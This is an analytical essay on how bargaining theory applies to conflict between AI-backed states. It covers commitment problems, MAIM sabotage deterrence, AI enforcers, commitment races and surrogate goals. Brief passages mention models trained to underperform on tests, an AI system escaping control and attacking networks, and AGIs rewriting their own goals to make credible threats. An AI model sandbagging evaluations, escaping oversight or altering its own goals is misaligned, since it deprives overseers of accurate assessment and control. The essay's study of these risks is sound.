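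Two programs that each wait to see what the other does could wait forever. Tennenholtz's early solution (2004) was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such constructions brittle, since a trivial difference between two programs would stop them cooperating. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program instead checks what the other program would do, but occasionally cooperates without checking, so the chain of checks eventually ends. A cheat can exploit this slightly. If the program skips the check 1 percent of the time, the cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

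The theorem shows that good outcomes are possible, but not which one the two sides will choose. If A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is strong, it expects 0.52 from the deal above but 0.54 from offering 0.3 and risking war, so it would refuse the deal. A different deal could give a strong B 0.55 and a weak B 0.3. A would then expect 0.60, a strong B would also gain, and a weak B would lose nothing. B would prefer the first deal, and clashing demands could still prevent an agreement.

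Bad outcomes remain possible even when actors can read each other's programs. A theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that this ability doesn't remove the equilibria that existed without it. In Salib and Goldstein's game, where attacking is the best response to an attack, two programs that always attack would still be in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal standard and say that no present-day human institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet it.

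### Deals that no procedure can save

When neither side can prove what it knows, some worthwhile deals will fail under any negotiating procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller with one object and one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Both are indifferent to risk, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. If the ranges of their possible values overlap and have no gaps, no procedure can guarantee that the object is sold every time the buyer values it more than the seller does.

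The reason is that each side gains by exaggerating. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and they name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. A seller who values the object at 0.5 does best to ask for about 0.58, while a buyer who values it at 0.7 does best to offer 0.55. They don't trade, although a sale at 0.6 would have left each 0.1 better off.

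No other procedure produces a larger average gain in this case. This one leads to a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25, so about 44 percent of the worthwhile sales never happen. The missed sales are the least valuable ones, so they account for only about 16 percent of the possible gains.

The theorem applies when the two sides don't know whether any deal would benefit them both. This could happen if one AI-backed actor wanted to buy a computing cluster from another. The theorem doesn't explain the war in the opening example, where everyone knows that some deal beats fighting. A rule that always gave A half the prize would prevent every war there, but A would rather gamble if it is free to choose its demand.

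Hidden strength on both sides can cause a similar problem. Suppose each of two rivals has a 20 percent chance of having a secret weapon, which would give it an 80 percent chance of beating a rival without one. If both have the weapon or neither does, the odds are even. An actor with the weapon expects to win 74 percent of the time, so if fighting would lose it the equivalent of 10 percent of what is at stake, it won't accept less than 64 percent. If both have the weapon, no split will satisfy them, although both would accept half if each knew the other had it.

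An honest mediator can't solve the problem in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by listening to both sides and proposing a price, because the theorem covers that procedure. The mediator would have to add money or check what the two sides say. In the example with values between 0 and 1, guaranteeing every worthwhile sale would take a subsidy of one-sixth, which is as much as those sales are worth on average. Checking looks more promising, because the theorem depends on people being able to lie about their values and doesn't apply when they prove them, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's agents can.

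### Whether AI would make strength easier to judge

AI will probably make military strength harder to judge at first and easier later. Analysts can use satellite photos to find tanks and to estimate how much computing power a data centre holds, but not to see which algorithms the computers are running. Two data centres that look identical could contain systems of very different ability, and a developer can use its best model for months without releasing it. Spies can find out some of this, but a government can't be sure what they have missed.

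Tests help, but they mostly show the least a system can do, because a developer could hold a better model back or train one to do badly on purpose. This matters less when a strong actor wants to prove its strength, since it only has to show it is at least that strong. The harder problem is that demonstrating a capability can make it useless. If an AI system proves it can break into a rival's network, the rival can find the flaw and fix it. The two sides could avoid this by building a separate network for tests, but they would have to agree that success there predicts success in a war.

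Better forecasting could remove one cause of disagreement. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win, so analysts who share information but still disagree must be struggling with the complexity of the problem. AI systems might handle that complexity better, but their forecasts would still depend on the information they had. In 1904, a superb Russian forecaster with poor information about the Japanese army could have been far too confident about Russia's chances.

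Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that AI systems could also copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the copies meeting in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but can't act on anything outside. They report only what each side's rules allow, and if one tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. A human inspector who saw B's weak point would remember it, but the copies could report that B had a 60 percent chance of winning and then be deleted. If they could report strength alone, ordinary unravelling might be enough to prevent the war in that example.

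Both sides would need to trust the box, and each would need to know that the copy it inspected matched the system it would face. Even a faithful copy would be hard to interpret. Today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous numbers of learned values called weights, and nobody can yet reliably predict from the weights what a system will do in a new situation. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

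A trusted AI intermediary would face many of the same difficulties. Unlike an ordinary mediator, it could check secrets that neither side would show the other. But someone has to build it, and each side would have good reason to suspect one that the other had trained.

Imperfect inspections can also do harm. In the opening example, B's cost of war is either high or low. Suppose A now receives an inspection result indicating which it is. The result is sometimes wrong, and A knows how often.

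| How often the inspection is right | Chance of war if A first thought high cost 30% likely | Chance of war if A first thought high cost 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a guess) | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% | 15% |
| 90% | 7% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If A initially thinks B's cost is 30 percent likely to be high, A makes the safe demand and there is no war. A slightly informative inspection can make A confident enough to demand more, and when that confidence is wrong, the result is war. If A would have made the larger demand anyway, a good enough inspection makes war less likely. This supports Clifton's warning that small improvements in disclosure could make conflict worse, even if perfect disclosure would prevent it.

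The order in which AI systems gain different abilities therefore matters. Clifton points out that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they could inspect a rival or build a more transparent successor. Even systems that could build such a successor might not want to spend the time while a rival was catching up. Much later, whole civilisations of AI systems might be so complex that only resource-intensive simulations could show whether they would fight. Developers could make inspection easier by agreeing on compatible designs early, but they would have to do so while they were still competing and had secrets to protect.

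## Keeping an agreement while power shifts

Two rivals could go to war even if they knew everything about each other. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that uncertainty about an opponent's strength and resolve is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Uncertainty doesn't explain Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939 well either. When British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, they made concessions that might have satisfied him. They went to war once they were fairly sure that nothing they were willing to give would be enough.

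Powell argues that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its later strength, because once it is stronger it will gain by breaking the promise and nobody will be able to stop it. Its declining rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while its odds are better.

### How a decline leads to war

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 today and will later divide another worth V. If they fight today, A wins both prizes with probability p. If they wait, A's chance of winning a war over the later prize falls to q. Fighting reduces A's payoff by a, whether it happens now or later.

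If A waits, the most B can give it today is the whole of today's prize. Later, B only has to offer what A would expect from fighting at its new, worse odds. So:

- A's value for fighting now = p(1 + V) − a
- A's value for waiting = at most 1 + qV − a

The cost a appears in both lines and cancels, so A fights when

V(p − q) > 1 − p

The left side is how much of the future A loses by waiting, and the right side is the most B can add to A's expected share of today's prize to compensate.

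| Value of the future (V) | A's chance now | A's chance later | V(p − q) | 1 − p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | War |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Peace |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.5 | War |

The war in the top row is a waste for both sides. If each loses 0.1 by fighting, A expects 1.5 from the war and B expects 0.3, whereas a peaceful split could give A 1.6 and B 0.4. To get 1.6, A would need all of today's prize and 0.6 of the later one. But by the time the later prize is divided, B could expect 0.6 from a war, so it would never leave A more than 0.4 of that prize.

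When V is 100 and the odds are even, A attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than half a percentage point. This sensitivity to small shifts in power is the main reason to worry about AI-backed actors. If AI means that most of what they care about lies in the future, a rising actor has almost nothing it can offer now to compensate a rival for a slightly worse position later.

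### What could make the decline less dangerous

The derivation assumes that both sides agree about p and q, that neither minds risk, and that a war settles everything for good. It also assumes that B can compensate A only out of today's prize. If B could hand over something that kept its value and would still be useful in a war, such as half its chip factories, A's chances of winning might not fall.

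B also gets the whole surplus in the later bargain. If A got it instead, the right side of the condition would rise to 1 − p + a + b, where b is B's cost of fighting. That makes little difference when V is 100 and the costs are small.

It makes more difference if war destroys a fixed fraction d of everything, including the future. As V becomes very large, an A that expects the best possible terms later will fight only if

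(p − q)(1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of everything, A's chance of winning has to fall by more than 11 percentage points to cause war, so the fall from 0.5 to 0.4 no longer does. But A would still attack if it expected the worst terms later, and B may have trouble convincing it to expect better.

Risk aversion can help in the same way. In Forethought's example, where each side values resources logarithmically, an even chance of getting 10,000 units or 1 is worth 100 guaranteed units. If A's chance of winning later fell to 0.4, B would still give up as many as 9,749 units to avoid the gamble, and A would accept as few as 40. A has no reason to attack now if it expects to get more than 100 from that bargain. But if A's chance fell to 0.001, B would insist on at least 9,908 units. That would leave A with at most 92, so A would do better to attack now. Risk aversion can therefore remove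 the reason to attack early when the expected shift in power is modest, but not when the other side is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Slow change is also much safer than fast change. Suppose a new prize worth 1 arrives every year, V stays at about 100, and A's chance of winning starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.004 a year. Each year A loses about 0.4 of future value, which B can make up out of that year's prize. After 25 years A's chance has fallen to 0.4 without a war. If it fell that far in a single year, A would lose about 10, more than the year's prize could make up, and would attack.

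### First strikes and other broken promises

Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of the prize and the odds are even, except that whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. Attacking first is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to each side, and no split gives both of them 0.54. In general, if striking first adds f to a side's chance of winning and being struck first subtracts f, no split is safe when

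2f(1 − d) > d

If the first attacker won only 55 percent of the time, attacking would be worth 0.495, slightly less than an even split. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another case of shifting power, since a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Here too, both sides would prefer a settlement to war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Cyberweapons that could disable a rival's command networks within minutes might make f very large.

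Sometimes a concession itself shifts power. Israel and Syria fought over the Golan Heights partly because whoever holds high ground is harder to defeat. A state might give up one hill if no further demands would follow, but losing the hill makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon showed that this need not cause a war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, because one side can keep asking for a little more and the other can keep giving it. War follows when a concession makes power jump, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell adds that the jump has to be fairly large to cause war if war always destroys a fixed share of the benefits. A concession of computing power could cause such a jump if a state needed a certain amount to automate its AI research.

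Peace can also be too expensive to maintain. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to dictatorship. If two states each own half of all resources and spend 30 percent of their share on arms forever, each is left with 0.35 of the total. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources but leave the winner with no one to arm against. With an even chance of winning, each state would value the war at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both would do better still by disarming, but neither would want to disarm first.

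A leader may also be unable to trust people at home. Suppose a ruler enjoys her country's wealth only while she is in office, and has a 50 percent chance of staying there if she settles and a 90 percent chance if she wins a war. If each country is equally likely to win and war destroys a tenth of the prize, war is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 to her. A settlement would have to give her country 81 percent of the prize to match that, and the other country won't give up more than 55 percent. Her domestic rivals could promise to look after her if she kept the peace, but she has no reason to believe them.

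### The race for superintelligence

*Superintelligence* means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the first state to build it gains a decisive strategic advantage, its rival's chance of winning a later war falls to about zero. The rival wouldn't fight a war it was certain to lose, so its cost of fighting no longer cancels, and it attacks now if

p(1 + V) > 1 + a

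If V is 100 and the lagging state has a 10 percent chance of winning today, war is worth 10.1 to it before subtracting its losses, while waiting is worth at most 1. It should then attack unless its losses from the war would be more than nine times everything at stake today. A nuclear war might well cause losses that large. But the lagging state doesn't need to win a war if it can stop its rival's project by sabotage, which would do it far less harm.

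In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that a leading state with no wish to dominate anyone could reassure its rivals. If the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, for example, Russia would have to trust every later president as well as the current one.

How far a rival falls behind matters more than when someone crosses a threshold. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI systems stay nearly as good as American ones. The danger comes from a lead that grows suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely cause would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. A recursion could also produce a system that nobody controls, so even an ally has a reason to want the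 recursion stopped.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this temptation to attack into a form of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM). Each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner control over everyone else. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference in a training run to physical attacks on data centres. This threat should deter bids for dominance, since they would probably fail.

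The threat is plausible partly because AI development is hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. To make the arrangement more stable, they want states to agree on a series of increasingly severe responses, discuss what would provoke each one, and allow inspections. They would also discourage states from hardening their data centres against attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable by limiting their defences against nuclear missiles.

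Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anyone. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that MAIM's threat gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because the state would lose about as much by giving the project up as by having rivals destroy it.

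Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, and both stopping and losing the project to sabotage are worth 0. A state with even a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage should keep going. To deter it, its rivals would have to impose a further loss of more than 11 if they caught it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would suffer further losses anyway, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and face escalating attacks. These losses could be enough to deter it, but the plan is supposed to avoid escalating attacks between nuclear powers.

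Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to prevent the attack. He repeats the earlier RAND warning that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other intensely and unsure when to act.

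*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's designers admit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race more dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals, for example, have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a breakthrough inside a data centre, unlike a power grid failure, could leave no visible sign, so a vague threat is more likely to lead to an attack on a project that posed no danger.

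### Resilience or restraint

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the promises alone would not be enough. Each country would also improve its intelligence about the other, keep up in AI development, and protect its computing systems by dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

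MAIM would keep data centres vulnerable, while Mazarr would protect them. Protection makes a first strike less rewarding, which reduces the danger of a surprise attack, but it also prevents a lagging state from stopping a rival that is about to leave it far behind. Which plan is better depends largely on how suddenly power would shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and to take years to produce real military advantages. If he is right, a rising power could compensate its rival along the way. If recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, protecting data centres would do little to reassure the side falling behind.

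Rivals could also agree to develop AI more slowly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford writes that the United States could either keep racing and risk Chinese strikes or negotiate a slower pace for both countries, which would preserve a balance of power. But each country would still have to trust the other not to race in secret, so a slowdown needs enforcement too.

### Growing in step

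Forethought suggests that two powers could keep their agreed balance as they both expand. If one grew faster than agreed or tried to seize more than its share, the other would retaliate. Each power would then make many small promises instead of one large one, and breaking any of them would risk losing future cooperation.

Salib and Goldstein's game shows when that threat is enough. Suppose two sides play it repeatedly. Each gets 3,000 in every peaceful period. A side that cheats gets 5,000 while the other still cooperates, and after that both get 1,000 a period. Let δ be the value today of one unit received next period, so a more patient side has a higher δ. Keeping the agreement is best when

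3,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,000 + 1,000δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5,000 − 3,000) / (5,000 − 1,000) = 0.5. A side that values next period at least half as much as this one will keep its word, if it expects the other to do the same.

According to Forethought, an agreement requires both sides to be patient and able to observe each other's resources and capabilities, and no single act of cheating can be decisive. The same game gives some idea of how strict these requirements are. With δ at 0.9, cheating would pay if it could go unnoticed for seven periods, but not for six. It would also pay, even if the other side noticed immediately, if it had more than a 44 percent chance of producing permanent dominance, worth 5,000 in every later period.

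The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked partly because satellites and inspectors could count missiles. Forethought worries that a state might secretly assemble whatever it needed to break away. AI could make this worse by increasing how much a cheater gains before anyone notices and responds. Shortening that delay would help, and AI systems might detect violations and respond to them faster than governments do. But a faster response leaves less time to check whether the alarm was false.

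### Agreements with an end date

Another way to rely less on a promise is to limit how long it lasts. In Forethought's version, the first agreement might cover only resources that will be useful within about 20 years, and the parties would commit to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. A review clause may have made the Antarctic Treaty possible.

If the two powers' relative strength is changing, though, a review means bargaining again under the new balance of power. In the simple model, the agreement would divide today's prize and leave V for later, which is the situation that made A attack. Both sides would also know the review date in advance, so each would have a reason to build up its strength before then, and the original agreement could collapse early.

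Short agreements work best when power changes little during each one. They could also give two rivals time to build a stronger arrangement, but they can't replace one if one side expects to be far ahead when the agreement comes up for review.

### AI systems that bind their owners

A state could give an AI system the power to punish cheating and then give up control of it. Forethought compares this to the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. A threat to retaliate is often hard to believe because, once deterrence has failed, retaliation no longer does any good. An AI system could retaliate anyway. It could also respond to a small violation with a small punishment, which makes it more useful than a device that can only launch missiles.

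Each state could also set up a punishment for itself. It would build the terms of the agreement into systems that could damage its own assets if it broke the agreement, and would let the other side inspect those systems.

Suppose B has promised A 40 units of a future prize worth 100. B gains 40 by breaking the promise, so the system must be able to destroy at least 40 units of what B owns. If it would detect a violation only 80 percent of the time, it must be able to destroy at least 50. The system could also do this damage by mistake. With a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, B would have about a 40 percent chance of suffering at least one within 50 years.

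A would also need to know that the AI system would punish B, and nobody can yet reliably verify this by inspecting a model. B might keep important assets out of the system's reach, or use its growing technical skill to remove the system later. Even a system that could enforce the agreement today might fail once B became much more capable, which is when A would need it.

### A shared enforcer or a shared project

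The two powers could build an enforcer together instead of binding themselves separately. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military force run by AI systems that both countries have designed to uphold the agreement. The force would have to be strong enough to defeat whichever country broke the agreement.

No one has managed to build a world police force like this, and Forethought explains that the temptation to capture it would be too great. A human general can take bribes or side with his own country. AI systems might in principle be easier to check and harder to corrupt, but one side could secretly sabotage their training, or the systems could turn out to serve neither country, as they do in *AI 2027*.

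Transferring power is also hard. Neither country would want to give up its weapons while the other kept its own, so they might hand them over to the enforcer in small, matched steps. Fearon's result about concessions suggests this could work as long as each step changed the balance only slightly. But at some point the enforcer would become stronger than either country, and a country that expected to lose from this could attack just before it happened. Both countries would also have to finish the transfer before one gained a decisive advantage over the other.

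Forethought also mentions Goldstein and Salib's proposal that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly, so that both would own the most capable systems and neither would fall behind. The early members of what became the European Union followed a similar strategy when they merged their trade policies and other functions, partly to become so dependent on one another that war would be hard to imagine.

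A country already ahead would give up its lead by joining a shared project, so it would probably demand a larger share in return. Each partner could also copy what it learned and continue development in secret. If the partnership broke up, the country with more computing power could turn the shared knowledge into a lead faster. Joint development would therefore still need inspections of each country's data centres, though cheating might be less tempting if the shared project had most of the best researchers and equipment.

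Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would make a great-power agreement possible, but is more hopeful than not. The methods could reinforce each other, though Forethought warns that leaders might reject the most promising ones simply because they seem too strange.

### Whether AI could end wars of this kind

Writers on international relations often call the danger of war between a rising power and an established one the *Thucydides trap*, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a growing Athens. A more ambitious argument for an AI enforcer is that it could let states escape this trap permanently.

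Citizens can trust each other's contracts because a state will punish whoever breaks them. Groups of states have sometimes created a similar authority over themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government. No global institution has been trustworthy enough for rival great powers to do the same. But an AI system might come with a much stronger guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely.

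On this view, people could leave the details to AI systems, provided the systems were able to construct the agreement and leaders trusted them. Leaders might come to trust them gradually, because AI systems would already be running much of the economy and the armed forces. Small agreements could then lead to larger ones, as each side became more willing to give up weapons permanently.

The enforcer wouldn't have to be perfect either. Suppose a war today is worth 20 units to A after subtracting the costs of fighting, and an agreement would give A 40 if the enforcer worked and nothing if it failed. A should accept if it thinks the enforcer has a more than 50% chance of working.

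The most serious reply is that the danger may grow faster than rivals' ability to commit. Faster technological change shifts power more quickly, which makes promises harder to keep. It also makes rivals more afraid of losing, which could push them towards an agreement or an attack. One rival might gain a decisive advantage while they are still designing and testing an enforcer, and then no longer need it.

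This reply seems stronger for the near future. One successful project is enough to create the danger, but an enforcer works only if both sides can build, check and trust it, and their leaders agree to hand over real power. It also has to be in place before one side wins, because after that it could only enforce the winner's wishes. The hopeful argument is more convincing if states slow development long enough for verification tools to catch up, or if power shifts gradually for other reasons.

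### What the United States and China have agreed

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington for two days in September 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had earlier announced plans for a line on which the two countries could discuss AI incidents. The White House then said that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

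The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. A direct channel would let either country quickly warn the other about a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that Bessent wanted no illusions about the two countries' differences, and that they would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year.

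EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The announced plans do not commit either country to slow its AI development, open its data centres to inspection, share future resources or refrain from attacking the other's projects.

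A warning channel could still prevent some wars. If an American AI system escaped control and attacked Chinese networks, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that this was an accident and not a first strike. But Beijing may have little reason to believe the call if Washington would give the same explanation for a deliberate attack. Regular exchanges about testing could make such a warning easier to check. They would do much less to prevent a war if one country fully understood its rival's progress and expected to be at that rival's mercy within a year.

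## Incompatible demands, threats and the wish to harm

AI might let rivals make unbreakable promises, which would solve the problem of trust, but they could still fight. An actor that can commit to keeping an agreement can also commit to refusing one, and it may have to decide what to refuse before it knows what its rival has decided.

### Clashing demands

Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 1. Each binds itself to demand 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 without knowing the other's choice. If the two demands add up to no more than 1, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise they fight, and each ends up with 0.1. A's payoffs are:

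| A's demand | B demands 0.3 | B demands 0.5 | B demands 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let q be the chance, in A's opinion, that B will settle for 0.3, and suppose A expects B to demand 0.5 otherwise. Demanding 0.5 then gives A 0.5 for certain, so demanding 0.7 is better when

0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.5

which means q > 2/3. If B thinks the same about A, both demand 0.7 and both get 0.1, though an even split would have given each of them 0.5.

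Each side was wrong only about what the other would demand; neither was hiding its strength or would have broken a promise. Clifton argues that no amount of credibility or disclosure removes this problem, because agents will sometimes have to commit while they are still unsure what others will commit to. A more destructive war would make both sides more careful, but it wouldn't eliminate the risk. If fighting left each side with −1, A would demand 0.7 only if it put q above about 0.88, but it could still be that confident and wrong.

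### The race to commit first

If B saw A's demand of 0.7 before choosing its own, B would settle for 0.3, since a fight would give it only 0.1. There would be no war, but A would get more than twice as much as B. Each side therefore wants to commit to its demand before the other does.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel, as long as the other driver notices in time. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

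In such a race, what an agent knows when it commits matters more than the time at which it commits. An agent that has learned of a rival's commitment will adapt to it, so each has a reason to commit before learning much. All would do better if everyone thought for longer, but each can gain by committing early.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining rule would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Years later they meet and fight an all-out war. In Tomasik's dispute over wildlife, these two rules give almost the same result, but if each side insisted on the rule slightly better for it, no deal would satisfy both, and they would fight.

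Even highly capable agents could end up committed to incompatible demands. An agent could deter greedy commitments by deciding never to accept less than a fair share, whatever its rival had committed to, but this works only if the rival knows about the policy before committing. If A has already bound itself to demand 0.7 because it expected B to be more flexible, B's firmness will cause the fight it was supposed to prevent.

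Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against or care less about their reputations. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks us to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

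The case for optimism is also unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent system could resist its rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the method might work, but now mainly as a way to stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

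Another possible remedy is a cooling-off period, in which each side announces a demand that becomes binding only after a delay. If the demands clash, either side can withdraw its own before then. But someone would have to enforce the delay, and each side would want to wait for the other to withdraw.

### How threats pay

A side can also improve its share by making the other's disagreement point worse. Suppose that A and B would each get 0.3 without a deal and that they always split the surplus evenly, so each gets 0.5. A then finds a way to hurt B if the talks fail. This would cut B's disagreement point to 0.1 and cost A 0.05, leaving A with 0.25. A's share of the new settlement is

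0.25 + (1 − 0.25 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.575

If B believes the threat and settles, A gains 0.075 without harming anything. Under an even-split rule, any threat that would hurt B more than it hurts A improves A's share.

Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whereas both people in an ordinary trade are glad they met.

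If Bob refuses, Alice gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so he can ignore her unless she has bound herself to do it. Suppose A demands 0.2 from each rival it meets and threatens harm that would cost the rival 0.3 and A 0.05. If A can't bind itself, nobody pays and A has no reason to threaten anyone. If it can, most rivals would rather pay 0.2 than lose 0.3. But suppose 30 percent of them have bound themselves never to pay, and A can't tell which ones. Threatening is still worth

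0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.125

to A on average, so it threatens everyone and carries out 30 percent of its threats. Each of those destroys 0.35. A would stop only if more than 80 percent of its rivals refused to pay. This is why Clifton warns that making commitments more credible could increase the total losses from conflict.

AI systems might go further and rewrite their own goals. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), a system would have a reason to do this if other agents could see at least part of its goals and would treat it differently because of them. It might give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm its other interests (an idea from Omohundro), or an enormous dislike of giving in to blackmail. Each change could benefit the system that made it. But if a system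 that always carries out its threats threatens one that never gives in, neither will back down, just as two drivers without steering wheels cannot swerve.

### How much carried-out threats could destroy

Forethought worries that even a few carried-out threats could cancel out the gains from trade. Some moral views give much more weight to bad things than to good ones, and some bad things might take fewer resources to produce.

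Suppose people spend 98 of 100 units of resources on things worth 1 per unit and the other 2 on carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary unit does good, the total value is 98 − 100 = −2. Even if trade doubled the value of the good uses, spending 4 units on threats would make the total negative.

The factor of 50 is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If good and bad counted equally, spending 2 units on threats would reduce the total only from 100 to 96. Forethought says it hasn't looked deeply into threats, and that people are reluctant to publish about them because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

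Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a law against threats or that it would last. The groups with the most to gain from extortion would have a reason to oppose the law. People with good values might be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

### Threats against something harmless

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives an AI agent so that other agents will threaten something the principal doesn't care about. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

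*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 but Bob loses nothing.

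This doesn't require anyone to decide who deserves what, and it doesn't make Alice worse off. But it has several conditions:

- **Alice has to believe in the surrogate goal.** If she suspects that the agent doesn't really care about burned money, she will threaten Bob's business.
- **She needs some reason to switch.** If both threats cost her the same and work equally well, she may still choose the harmful one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could hurt him if Alice doesn't understand the scheme.
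- **Bob must not become bolder because he is safe.** Once a refusal costs him nothing, he would like his agent to refuse every time. If Alice expects this, she has no reason to go along with the surrogate goal.

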